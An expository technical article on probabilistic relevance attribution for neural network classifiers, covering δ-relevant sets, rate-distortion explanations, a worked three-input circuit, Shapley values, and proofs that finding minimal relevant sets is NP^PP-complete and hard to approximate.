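# Probabilistic relevance attribution for classification networks

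## What it means for an input variable to be relevant, shown on a three-input circuit

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as a photograph to "cat" or "dog". The input is a list of numbers, called its variables, such as the brightness values of the photograph's pixels. Relevance attribution scores or selects the input variables that one particular prediction depends on. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this task from feature selection, which looks for a set of variables that matter across all inputs. A variable that matters a great deal in general may not matter for a particular prediction.

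The probabilistic version is based on an experiment that anyone with access to the classifier can run. We keep some variables at their actual values, replace the others with random values, and run the classifier on the result. If the prediction almost always stays the same, the kept variables were enough to produce it, and a small set that passes this test is a reasonable candidate for what the prediction depends on. Both "almost always" and "random" need careful definitions. Finding the smallest such set is a separate, hard problem.

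### Networks, heatmaps and a missing definition

The classifiers at issue are mostly ReLU networks. Such a network works in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b (the biases), and replaces every negative result with zero. That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, ϱ(z) = max{0, z}. With L layers the whole function is

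Φ(x) = W_L ϱ(W_{L−1} ϱ(… ϱ(W_1 x + b_1) …) + b_{L−1}) + b_L,

where the final layer skips the zeroing. Nothing in this formula is secret. But a network for photographs can have millions of weights, and reading them off tells nobody why one picture came out as "dog".

The usual remedy became the heatmap, or relevance map, which gives every input variable a score. For images, the scores are overlaid on the picture, often with red for pixels that count towards the class and blue for pixels that count against it. Methods for computing the scores differ a lot. Sensitivity analysis uses the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and distributes it backwards through the layers. LIME runs the classifier on many randomly altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the outputs, and uses the coefficients as scores.

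In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) complained that nobody had formally defined what makes an input variable relevant to a classification, and that researchers mostly judged heatmaps by comparing them with human intuition. That comparison is a weak check, because a map that highlights a dog's face looks right to a person even if the network's score depended on the grass. The complaint was fair for most heatmap methods, but a little too strong overall. A logical definition for yes/no circuits, discussed below under the name "prime implicant", had appeared in 2018, and Macdonald and colleagues themselves exempted Shapley values, which come from game theory.

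In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer fixed yes/no questions about 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and 11% as containing any formal definition of what the explanation was supposed to achieve. The team checked only 25 answers by hand and found 88% agreement, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is far too wide to be explained by the model's errors. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% of whom said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

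One approach is to write down axioms that relevance scores must satisfy. A typical one, sensitivity, requires that if an input and a baseline differ in a single variable and receive different predictions, that variable must get a nonzero score. It also requires a zero score for any variable the function does not depend on. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) accepts such axioms as meaningful sanity checks but objects that they do not define a correct explanation. Attribution methods often disagree, and without a definition of relevance there is no way to tell which of two conflicting explanations is wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

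### Distortion, rate and the δ-relevant set

Macdonald and colleagues start from an input x with d variables, each between 0 and 1, and a classifier Φ whose output, also between 0 and 1, is its score for the class in question. They keep the variables in a chosen set S at their values in x and replace the others with random values drawn from a chosen probability distribution, called the reference distribution. The result is the obfuscated input y.

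The distortion of S is half the expected squared change in the score:

D(S) = E[½(Φ(x) − Φ(y))²].

The factor ½ is a convention. If the score hardly moves however the random values fall, the distortion is close to zero and S contained what mattered. Holding every variable fixed gives distortion exactly zero, but that is a useless explanation, so the size of S has to count as a cost. This size is the rate. The rate-distortion function gives the smallest rate that keeps the distortion within a limit ε:

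R(ε) = min{ |S| : D(S) ≤ ε }.

The names come from information theory, where the same trade-off governs lossy compression. A shorter file loses more detail, and the aim is to find how short it can get before the loss becomes unacceptable. Here, the variables in S are a compressed description of the input, which must preserve the classifier's score but need not contain enough information to reconstruct the picture.

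For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1 there is a more direct way to put it. S is a δ-relevant set if the prediction survives randomisation with probability at least δ:

P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y_S = x_S) ≥ δ.

Here y_S = x_S means that y agrees with x on the variables in S. When both outputs are 0 or 1, their squared difference is 0 if the prediction stays the same and 1 if it changes, so its expected value is the probability of a change. If the prediction stays the same with probability p, then D(S) = (1 − p)/2, and p ≥ δ holds exactly when D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2. Finding the smallest δ-relevant set is therefore the same task as evaluating R at ε = (1 − δ)/2.

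With graded scores, the size of the distortion does not show whether the predicted class changes. Suppose the classifier predicts "dog" whenever the score exceeds 0.5. A drop from 0.9 to 0.6 produces a distortion of ½ · 0.3² = 0.045 but leaves the class unchanged, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the class with a distortion of only 0.0002. Distortion measures the change in the score, so it can mislead a reader who cares only about the decision.

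The extreme case δ = 1 is an older idea. A set that preserves the prediction for every possible value of the other variables is called a sufficient reason. Logicians call it an implicant, or a prime implicant if no variable can be removed without losing the guarantee. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a function that outputs 1 when a string of eight bits contains three zeros in a row. In the string 01000010, the zeros in positions three, four and five settle the output whatever the other bits are, and so do the zeros in positions four, five and six. Each triple is a prime implicant, and neither is a better explanation than the other. Smallest relevant sets are often not unique, as one would expect when the input contains the same evidence twice.

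Relaxing to δ < 1 saves only one variable in the eight-bit example. Fixing just positions four and five, which the two triples share, preserves the output unless both neighbours are 1, so the output is preserved with probability 3/4. The saving is much larger for images. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that pasting a carefully designed patch over a small region can often change an image classifier's output. A sufficient reason has to rule out every such patch, so it must cover most of the picture, however small the dog is. Random pixels almost never form an adversarial patch, so a set that allows rare failures can stay close to the dog.

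Wäldchen and colleagues also argue that practitioners were already using the relaxed notion, since many heuristic methods and tests randomise the supposedly unimportant variables and measure how much the output changes. One popular method, anchors, searches for a rule that satisfies the same inequality, with random inputs drawn from the neighbourhood of x. Wäldchen and colleagues think any good explanation should contain a δ-relevant set, so that a reader can conclude that fixing those variables will very probably preserve the classification. They do not claim that such a set is a complete explanation.

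### The circuit worked by hand

A circuit with three yes/no inputs is small enough to check every set. Wäldchen and colleagues use this one to show how a Boolean circuit becomes a neural network:

Φ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x3).

As a ReLU network it reads

Φ(x) = 1 − ϱ(1 − ϱ(x1 + x2 − 1) − ϱ(1 − x3)).

The first layer has two neurons. One computes the AND as ϱ(x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The other computes the NOT as ϱ(1 − x3). The second layer subtracts both outputs from 1 and sets negative results to 0, so it gives 0 if at least one of the two neurons outputs 1, and 1 if neither does. The output layer swaps 0 and 1, which gives the OR. The same construction works for any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, which is why hardness results for circuits carry over to networks.

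At the input x = (1, 1, 1), the AND is on, the NOT is off, and the output is 1. By eye, the relevant variables are x1 and x2, because they switch on the AND, while x3 does nothing to help. A slope-based heatmap does not show this. The second-layer neuron receives exactly 0 at this input, and software usually takes the slope of ϱ at 0 to be 0, so all three slopes are 0 and the heatmap is blank.

With fair coin flips as the reference distribution, the probabilistic test reduces to counting. Waeldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, take all the inputs that agree with x on S and find the fraction on which the output is still 1. With nothing fixed, there are eight inputs. The four with x3 = 0 all give 1, and of the four with x3 = 1 only (1, 1, 1) does, so the fraction is 5/8. The fractions for the other sets are calculated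 the same way.

| Variables held at 1 | Inputs that agree | Of these, output 1 | Probability of keeping the prediction | Distortion D(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 | 5/8 | 3/16 |
| x1 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| x2 | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| x3 | 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| x1 and x2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x2 and x3 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

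The rate-distortion function R(ε), the smallest number of variables that keeps the distortion within ε, follows from the last column. It is 2 for ε below 1/8, 1 for ε from 1/8 up to but not including 3/16, and 0 from 3/16 upwards. The two variables must be x1 and x2, and either is equally good when only one is needed. In terms of δ, a survival probability of up to 5/8 requires fixing no variables, a probability above 5/8 and up to 3/4 requires fixing one, and anything higher requires fixing both x1 and x2. That pair is also the only prime implicant at this input, which agrees with what one sees by eye.

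A low δ gives an empty explanation for this circuit because the circuit outputs 1 on most inputs. The empty explanation is appropriate, since this tendency accounts for much of the prediction. There is no natural value for δ, because a threshold of 0.6 is trivial on this circuit but could be demanding for a classifier with a thousand classes, where random inputs rarely fall in any particular class.

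### Fixing more can preserve less

Fixing another variable can lower the survival probability. In the table, fixing x3 alone lowers it from 5/8 to 1/4, and fixing x3 in addition to x1 lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. This happens because the NOT gate is off when x3 = 1, which removes one of the two routes to an output of 1. If x3 were set by a coin flip, that route would be open half the time. The actual value of x3 is therefore evidence against the prediction.

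Relevance in this sense is not monotone, since a set can be δ-relevant while a larger set that contains it is not. At δ = 3/4, for example, {x1} is δ-relevant and {x1, x3} is not. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a cat and a dog that a classifier labels "cat". Adding the dog's pixels to a set that covers the cat makes the label less secure. They regard this as the behaviour to expect from a sound definition, and it is hard to disagree, since counter-evidence should be able to weaken a classification. But it makes minimal relevant sets harder to find. If the measure were monotone, an algorithm could remove variables one at a time until any further removal would break the guarantee, and no smaller subset of the remaining variables would be δ-relevant. Because it is not monotone, such a subset may still exist when the algorithm stops.

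This problem does not affect sufficient reasons. If fixing a set of variables determines the output for every completion, adding variables to the set cannot change that, because fewer completions remain. Fixing {x1, x2} guarantees the prediction, and also fixing x3 preserves the guarantee. The problem arises only when δ < 1, which is the range people working with images want.

Fixing another variable can lower the survival probability at a single input, but Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) proved in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that it never lowers the average over all inputs. On this circuit, fixing x3 raises the average over all eight inputs from 17/32 to 13/16, more than fixing either of the other variables does. At (1, 1, 1), however, x3 is the worst single variable to fix, so an explanation of one prediction can differ greatly from an explanation of the classifier.

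### Dividing credit is a different task

The best-known attribution method with a precise definition is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the input variables. One first needs a value for every team S. A standard choice for classifiers is the expected output with S fixed, minus the expected output with nothing fixed:

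ν(S) = E[Φ(y) | y_S = x_S] − E[Φ(y)].

The Shapley value of variable i averages what i adds when it joins a team, over all teams it could join:

φ_i = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! · (ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)),

where the sum runs over the sets S that leave out i. The factorials have a simple meaning. Let the variables arrive one by one in random order, note by how much each arrival changes the expected output, and average over all orders.

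On the circuit, the expected output with S fixed is the survival probability from the table, because the original output is 1. The three variables can be fixed in six orders. If x1 is fixed first, which happens in two orders, the expected output rises from 5/8 to 3/4, a gain of 1/8. If x1 is fixed second, the gain is 1/4, whether it follows x2 (from 3/4 to 1) or x3 (from 1/4 to 1/2). If x1 is fixed last, in the remaining two orders, the expected output rises from 1/2 to 1. The average gain is (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2)/6 = 7/24. By symmetry, x2 also gets 7/24. For x3 the changes are −3/8 twice, −1/4 twice and 0 twice, which average to −5/24. The three values sum to 9/24 = 3/8, the difference between the actual output of 1 and the average output of 5/8.

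Both methods therefore start from the same eight numbers. Shapley values split a total, while the relevant-set approach, as Wäldchen and colleagues put the contrast, looks for small coalitions that are guaranteed to reach a given value. Neither result can replace the other. For example, adding the Shapley values of x1 and x2 to the starting level does not give the probability when both are fixed. The sum is 5/8 + 7/24 + 7/24 = 29/24, which is too large to be a probability, and the true figure is 1. For x1 alone, the sum is 11/12 and the true figure is 3/4. The Shapley value of x1 includes what it contributes when x2 is also fixed, and that contribution is absent when x2 is random.

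The statement "x1 and x2 suffice", in turn, leaves out that x3 counted against the prediction, which the Shapley value of −5/24 for x3 shows. A loan applicant might well want to know that one entry on the form counted against them.

Shapley values and sufficient reasons also treat redundant evidence differently. In an OR of two inputs that both equal 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/8, while either input alone is a sufficient reason. With more copies of the same clue, each copy's share of the credit shrinks, but the smallest sufficient set still contains only one copy. One copy is enough to check whether a prediction had any adequate basis, but not to find every place where a forbidden clue leaks into the input.

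### In what sense the approach is Bayesian

The word "Bayesian" applies here in two limited ways. First, the probabilities describe ignorance about the withheld inputs, since the circuit itself is deterministic. Someone who learns only that x1 = 1, and regards the other two bits as fair coins, should expect an output of 1 with probability 3/4. Second, the main technique for computing such probabilities in a deep network, assumed density filtering (ADF), comes from Bayesian statistics. ADF passes a distribution through successive steps and replaces it after each one with the closest member of a simple family. Macdonald and colleagues take it from Thomas Minka's 2001 thesis on approximate Bayesian inference and use Gaussians as the simple family. They apply it inside Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE), their method for finding a relevance map with low distortion and a low rate. But RDE is formulated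 as a minimisation problem and returns one map, without a prior or posterior over explanations.

Other methods do put a posterior on the scores. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, built BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, Bayesian versions of LIME and of a sampling method for Shapley values. Both treat the scores as unknown coefficients of a linear model, give them a Gaussian prior, and update on the classifier's outputs for randomly altered inputs, which yields a credible interval for each score. In one of their examples, from a criminal-justice dataset, the intervals after 100 altered inputs overlap so much that no variable is clearly the most important; after 2,000, one is. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, use the prior to include outside knowledge, such as the output of a different explanation method. In the simplest case, with a single variable,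 their posterior score is a weighted average of the prior guess and the estimate from n new samples, with weights proportional to λ and αwn, where λ is the confidence in the prior, α the precision of the samples and w their closeness to the input. In all three methods the uncertainty is about the scores, and more queries reduce it. More queries would not move the 3/4 for x1 on the circuit towards 0 or 1, because it measures how often the output stays the same when x1 is known and the other two bits are not. If it were estimated by sampling, the interval around the estimate would narrow towards 3/4.

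### Marginal and conditional replacements

When some variables are fixed, the random values of the others can either depend on the fixed values or ignore them. This choice makes no difference on the circuit because the bits are independent. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the two usual options. Conditional sampling draws the missing values from their distribution given the fixed ones, while marginal sampling draws them from their overall distribution. In an image with a fixed patch of fur, conditional sampling would mostly fill in more animal, while marginal sampling would fill in whatever pixels are common at those positions across all images.

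A small change to the circuit's reference distribution shows how conditional and marginal sampling differ. Let x1 and x2 always be equal, both 0 or both 1 with probability 1/2 each, and leave x3 an independent fair coin. With nothing fixed, the output is 1 with probability 3/4. Now fix x1 = 1. Under conditional sampling, x2 must also be 1, so the AND is on and the output is certain to be 1. This makes {x1} alone a perfect explanation. Marginal sampling still treats x2 as a fair coin, so the probability stays at 3/4 and fixing x1 makes no difference. Sarpong and Commey, who call the marginal version "interventional", note that the two agree only when the variables are independent.

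RDE uses the marginal version. Macdonald and colleagues draw a complete random input from the reference distribution and copy its values into the positions outside S, regardless of the values fixed in S. Their formula for δ-relevance contains a conditional probability, but they state it for uniform random bits, for which marginal and conditional sampling are the same. Bassan and colleagues write the same formula for an arbitrary distribution, where it means conditional sampling. "The probability that the prediction survives" can therefore refer to different quantities in different papers when the input variables are correlated, as they always are in images.

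*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes RDE as assuming independent, normally distributed variables, which fits only the simpler of its two variants. The other variant approximates the correlations between pixels, so that withheld pixels vary together as they do in the training data, but their values still do not depend on the pixels held fixed. Researchers also disagree about whether replacement values should be marginal or conditional on the fixed pixels. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends the marginal kind on causal grounds, while *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious problems with both.

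## Why the smallest relevant set is hard to find

Finding the smallest relevant set is hard even when the inputs are independent fair bits and nobody disputes how to draw the replacements. For the three-input circuit, a table of eight sets was enough. A circuit with 100 inputs has 2^100 sets, about 10^30, and computing a small set's survival probability directly means checking almost as many completions. Good algorithms can often avoid going through all the candidates, but Wäldchen and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm works for every circuit unless P = NP, which few specialists expect.

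Their results concern the yes/no question of whether, given a Boolean circuit Φ with d inputs, a particular input x and a number k, there is a δ-relevant set of at most k variables. Finding the smallest relevant set is at least as hard as answering this question, because comparing the size of that set with k gives the answer. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) describes a variant in which the user sets the size limit k and looks for the set with the lowest probability of changing the prediction. This variant is also at least as hard as the yes/no question, because comparing the lowest probability with 1 − δ answers it.

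The main theorem is that the question is NP^PP-complete. Wäldchen and colleagues proved this in 2019 for ½ ≤ δ < 1, and the 2021 journal version covers 0 < δ < 1.

### Searching for a set and counting its completions

Complexity theory sorts yes/no questions by the resources needed to answer them. P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that can be checked in polynomial time. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 look-ups, one per pair. Nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster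 than by trying every group of 300.

The standard NP question is whether some assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. This question is called SAT. Every question in NP can be translated into SAT in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would mean that P = NP.

The standard problem for the complexity class PP is a counting problem: decide whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. One satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, which is all SAT requires, but it is almost no evidence that most assignments satisfy the formula. Nobody knows a general way to prove that with a short proof.

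NP^PP combines the two. A "yes" answer must again have a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, but the computer may now consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers any PP question in one step. For relevant sets, the proof is the set S itself, and the oracle checks whether its survival probability reaches δ. The NP part of the difficulty is searching through the possible sets, and the PP part is checking the probability, which is hard even for a single set.

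A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it. Planning under uncertainty is also complete for NP^PP, and Macdonald and colleagues note that theorists assume this class is significantly harder than either NP or PP.

The theorem leaves out δ = 1 because checking a sufficient reason involves no counting. A single completion that changes the output refutes it. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is also hard, but good algorithms exist for some ways of representing a Boolean function. One such algorithm relies on the fact that a set without x_j is sufficient exactly when it is sufficient both with x_j = 0 and with x_j = 1. This equivalence fails for δ < 1. On the three-input circuit, {x1} preserves the prediction with probability 3/4, the average of 1 (when x2 = 1) and 1/2 (when x2 = 0). So {x1} is 3/4-relevant overall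 but not when x2 = 0.

### The reduction from E-MAJ-SAT

We can prove that a problem is as hard as any in NP^PP by translating into it a problem known to be complete for that class. Wäldchen and colleagues use E-MAJ-SAT, the problem of deciding, given a formula and a number k, whether some assignment to the first k variables makes the formula true for more than half of the assignments to the rest.

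E-MAJ-SAT differs from the relevant-set question in three ways. First, one can choose any values for the first k variables in E-MAJ-SAT, whereas an explanation can only keep a variable at its actual value or randomise it. Second, E-MAJ-SAT specifies which variables one controls, whereas an explanation may fix any k variables. Third, E-MAJ-SAT requires a probability above ½, and δ-relevance requires at least δ.

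To simulate a free choice of values, the proof gives each of the first k variables u_i a duplicate v_i, and sets the actual input to u_i = 0 and v_i = 1. Fixing u_i then stands for choosing 0, and fixing v_i stands for choosing 1. The translation works only if the random values of u and v agree, so the new circuit neutralises the cases where they differ, with the help of one extra random bit t:

Φ'(u, v, r, t) = Φ(u, r) XOR ((u ≠ v) AND t).

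Here r stands for the remaining variables, and XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If u and v differ anywhere, t determines whether the output flips, so the output is 1 with probability ½. Let a be the probability that u and v agree, and w the probability that Φ is true when they do. The output is then 1 with probability ½ + a(w − ½), which exceeds ½ exactly when a is positive and w exceeds ½. Fixing both u_i and v_i makes them always disagree, which gives probability ½ and fails. Fixing neither gives the average of the probabilities from fixing only u_i and fixing only v_i, so if it succeeds, at least one of those does too.

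The next step must prevent an explanation from using its k places on the wrong variables. Each variable in the permitted group gets a partner whose actual value is 1, and the circuit also requires, for every pair, that the variable has its actual value or its partner is 1. Fixing either member of a pair guarantees this condition for that pair. If both are random, it holds with probability 3/4. If a set contains neither member of three pairs, the output is 1 with probability at most (3/4)³ = 27/64, which is below ½. A successful set therefore uses at least k − 2 places on the pairs, leaving at most two for other variables. The proof makes these remaining places useless by replacing each variable outside the group with the XOR of three copies, which remains a fair coin flip unless the set contains all three.

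The last step of the proof moves the threshold. If a circuit is true with probability P, joining it by OR with an independent condition Π raises the probability to P + (1 − P)·P(Π). To move the threshold from ½ to 0.9, P(Π) must be just below 0.8, so that P = ½ gives slightly less than 0.9 and the next possible value of P gives at least 0.9. With d fair bits, that next value is ½ + 2^−d, so P(Π) must be set very precisely, which the proof does using a number of extra bits that grows as d². An AND lowers the threshold in the same way. A further addition makes the circuit output 1 at the actual input, so the prediction is preserved exactly when the circuit is true.

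The 2019 version moved the threshold before dealing with the choice of variables, so its argument about ignored pairs worked only when 27/64 was below δ. This holds for δ ≥ ½ but not for small δ. The journal version removes the restriction by dealing with the pairs while the threshold is still ½.

### Accepting either answer in borderline cases

The PP part of the difficulty comes from survival probabilities extremely close to δ. The difference between a probability of 0.9 and one of 0.8999999 rarely matters to someone who wants an explanation, so Wäldchen and colleagues define a gapped version of the problem with a tolerance γ. The correct answer is "yes" if some set of at most k variables is δ-relevant, and "no" if no set of at most k variables is even (δ − γ)-relevant. In all other cases, either answer is acceptable.

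With the gap, sampling is enough to check a set. One draws n = ⌈2 ln 3 / γ²⌉ random completions, runs the circuit on each, and accepts the set if at least a fraction δ − γ/2 of them preserve the prediction. By Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean, the probability of a wrong verdict is at most e^(−nγ²/2), which is at most 1/3 for this n. With δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, n is 220 and the acceptance threshold is 85%. By the same bound, 2,764 completions reduce the chance of error to one in a million. These numbers do not depend on how many inputs the circuit has. Without the gap, sampling might have to detect a difference of 2^−d, for which the formula would require more than 4^d completions.

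BPP is the class of questions that a polynomial-time algorithm with random choices can answer with an error probability of at most 1/3. Checking a set in the gapped version is in BPP, but the search over sets remains, so the whole question drops from NP^PP only to NP^BPP. Most theorists expect BPP to equal P, which would make NP^BPP equal to NP.

Wäldchen and colleagues point out that a slight change in the tolerance δ can lead to a very different smallest set, possibly sharing no variables with the original.

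### Why approximation fails as well

In practice, a set slightly larger than the smallest would be good enough. An approximation algorithm has factor c if it always returns a size k between the minimum k* and c·k*. Returning all d variables trivially achieves factor d. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, for any α between 0 and 1, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves factor d^(1−α) unless P = NP. When α is close to 0, d^(1−α) is only slightly better than the trivial factor d.

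The proof turns a SAT formula into a circuit whose smallest relevant set is small if the formula is satisfiable and very large if it is not. Even a crude approximation of the set's size is therefore enough to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

Take a formula Φ with d variables. The new circuit has q copies of each of them, u^(1), …, u^(q), where each u^(j) is a full list of d bits. It also has m' + p further inputs v_i. It computes

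Φ'(U, v) = Φ(u^(1) AND … AND u^(q)) OR (v_1 AND … AND v_{m'+p}),

where U stands for all the copies together and the ANDs inside Φ combine the copies of each variable separately. The input x' to explain consists entirely of 1s. The output there is 1 whatever Φ is, because all the v's are 1.

Fixing all q copies of a variable sets it to 1 inside Φ, while leaving them random makes it 0 unless all q happen to be 1. The choice of which copies an explanation fixes can therefore produce almost any assignment to Φ's variables. The table gives the sizes, with values for a ten-variable formula, δ = 0.9 and α = ½.

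| Quantity | Choice | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of each variable, q | ⌈log₂(d/(1 − δ))⌉ | 7 |
| Size limit if Φ is satisfiable, k' | dq | 70 |
| Surplus v's, p | ⌊log₂(1/δ)⌋ + 1 | 1 |
| Size limit if Φ is unsatisfiable, m' | ⌈max(2k'(k'^(1−α) + p^(1−α)), (2k')^(1/α) + 1)⌉ | 19,601 |
| Total number of inputs, d' | k' + m' + p | 19,672 |

Suppose first that some assignment satisfies Φ. We fix all copies of the variables it sets to 1, which takes at most dq = k' inputs, and randomise everything else. A variable that should be 0 comes out as 1 with probability 2^−q. There are at most d such variables, so the probability that at least one comes out as 1 is at most d·2^−q, which is at most 1 − δ by the choice of q. Therefore, with probability at least δ, Φ receives its satisfying assignment and Φ' outputs 1. In the example, fixing at most 70 inputs preserves the prediction with probability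 at least 1 − 10/128, or about 0.92.

Now suppose that no assignment satisfies Φ. The first half of the circuit is then always 0, so the output is 1 only if all the v's are 1. A set of at most m' variables leaves at least p of the v's random, so its survival probability is at most 2^−p. This is below δ by the choice of p, so no such set is δ-relevant. In the example, leaving out a single v reduces the survival probability to ½, so the smallest relevant set consists of all 19,602 v's.

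It remains to show that an approximation algorithm can tell the two cases apart, which requires k'·d'^(1−α) < m'. A power between 0 and 1 of a sum is at most the sum of the powers, so

k'·d'^(1−α) ≤ k'(k'^(1−α) + p^(1−α)) + k'·m'^(1−α).

The first term on the right is at most m'/2, because m' is at least twice that term. The second is less than m'/2, because m' > (2k')^(1/α) gives m'^α > 2k'. Their sum is therefore less than m'.

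Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm with approximation factor d'^(1−α) is run on the new circuit. If Φ is satisfiable, the minimum size is at most k', so the algorithm returns a set of size at most k'·d'^(1−α), which is less than m'. If Φ is unsatisfiable, the minimum size exceeds m', so the returned set is also larger than m'. Comparing the size of the returned set with m' therefore decides SAT in polynomial time, which is possible only if P = NP. In the example, the factor is √19,672, or about 140, so the returned set has size at most 9,818 if Φ is satisfiable and at least 19,602 if it is not.

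The construction is polynomial for each fixed α, but its degree grows as α shrinks. At α = 0.1, the same ten-variable formula needs an m' of about 2.9 × 10^21. The theorem describes how the achievable factor grows with the number of inputs, but gives no lower bound for a network of a particular size.

Allowing a tolerance γ does not make the problem easier. The proof still works with δ − γ in place of δ in the formula for p, and in the example p = 1 already covers every tolerance below 0.4. Choosing which copies to fix is hard because fixing a variable's copies at 1 can prevent a formula from being satisfied if it is true only when the variable is 0. If Φ contained no negations, fixing every copy would always be a best choice. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore call the lack of monotonicity essential to their proof. Bassan and colleagues found similar hardness when the replacement values come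 from a finite dataset, even though the probability is then easy to compute by counting. In that setting, finding a relevant set that contains no smaller relevant set is still NP-hard for neural networks.

The results above assume only P ≠ NP, which is still open. They do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that SAT with three variables per clause takes exponential time, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026), also on Computational Complexity, explains that the new algorithm is faster than exponential but still far from polynomial.

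The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matters more for the hope that very small sets might be easy to find. A picture with 784 pixels has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and the number of sets of k pixels out of d grows roughly as d^k. Koriche and colleagues cite a proof that finding the smallest sufficient reason is W[2]-hard in k, even for monotone networks. This is evidence that every algorithm must have k in the exponent of d, but only if a separate conjecture holds. The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to support that conjecture, which may well still be true.

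### From circuits to ReLU networks

These results also apply to ReLU networks because, as with the three-input circuit, the networks can imitate logic gates. A gate with any number of inputs needs at most two ReLU layers. The AND of the bits is ϱ(1 − Σ ϱ(1 − x_i)), since a single 0 among them makes the outer bracket 0 or less. The OR is 1 − ϱ(1 − Σ x_i). All weights and biases are −1, 0 or 1. A SAT formula in standard form is an AND of ORs, so Φ' fits into a fixed number of layers, however many variables the formula has, and the number of neurons grows only polynomially. An algorithm that efficiently found near-smallest relevant sets for every ReLU network would therefore solve SAT efficiently.

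The same holds for the rate-distortion function R(ε) at ε = (1 − δ)/2, so R(0.05) is the hard quantity at δ = 0.9. Macdonald (2020), in *Explaining Neural Network Decisions Is Hard*, describes relevance maps as a greedy strategy for computing this function, in which ranking the variables by score gives one candidate set of each size. According to the theorem, no efficient method can guarantee a good approximation of R(ε) for every network, even at a single value of ε.

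The proofs use uniform random bits, but people who explain image classifiers use other reference distributions. Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture, without proof, that the problem is also hard for many of the local distributions that the anchors method could use.

### What the theorem does not say about trained networks

A worst-case theorem rules out a method that succeeds on every network. The proof uses networks with a logical puzzle built into them, which a classifier trained on photographs of dogs may not contain. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that their analysis does not make the task impossible in practice, since people routinely solve problems that are NP-hard in general. Fortnow makes a similar point on the blog Computational Complexity, writing that P ≠ NP is compatible with SAT solvers and neural networks that work well on the problems people care about. But the theorem does not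 describe trained networks, so it also gives no reason to think that the task is easy for them.

The theorem also does not prevent us from checking a heuristic's output. If any method proposes 50 pixels, a few hundred runs of the network are enough to estimate their survival probability. This check cannot show that 50 is close to the minimum. Five pixels might have been enough, and no efficient procedure can rule that out for every network unless P = NP.

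Limiting a network's depth or the size of its weights does not make guarantees possible, because the hard examples already have a fixed number of layers and small weights. Wäldchen and colleagues see more promise in subtler restrictions that depend on the structure of the training data, but in 2021 they considered these too poorly understood to build on. They argue that until these restrictions are better understood, researchers have to rely on heuristics and test them thoroughly by experiment.

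## Passing Gaussians through a ReLU network: the 2019 heuristic step by step

Rate-Distortion Explanation (RDE), the heuristic that Macdonald and colleagues proposed in 2019, replaces both hard parts of the problem with easier computations. It adjusts a list of scores by gradient descent instead of searching through sets of variables, and it estimates the mean and variance of the network's output by passing Gaussian distributions through the layers instead of counting completions. Neither replacement comes with a guarantee. On the three-input circuit, the estimated distortions are off by up to 0.08, but they rank the sets correctly.

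### Scores in place of a set

A set either contains a variable or leaves it out, so nobody can improve a set by small steps. Macdonald and colleagues therefore give each variable a score s_i between 0 and 1 and redefine the obfuscated input as a blend:

y_i = s_i x_i + (1 − s_i) n_i.

Here n is a complete random input from the reference distribution. A score of 1 keeps the actual value and a score of 0 replaces it entirely with the value from n, so restricting the scores to 0 and 1 recovers the old definition. The rate becomes the sum of the scores, ‖s‖₁. The distortion D(s) is still half the expected squared change in the classifier's output.

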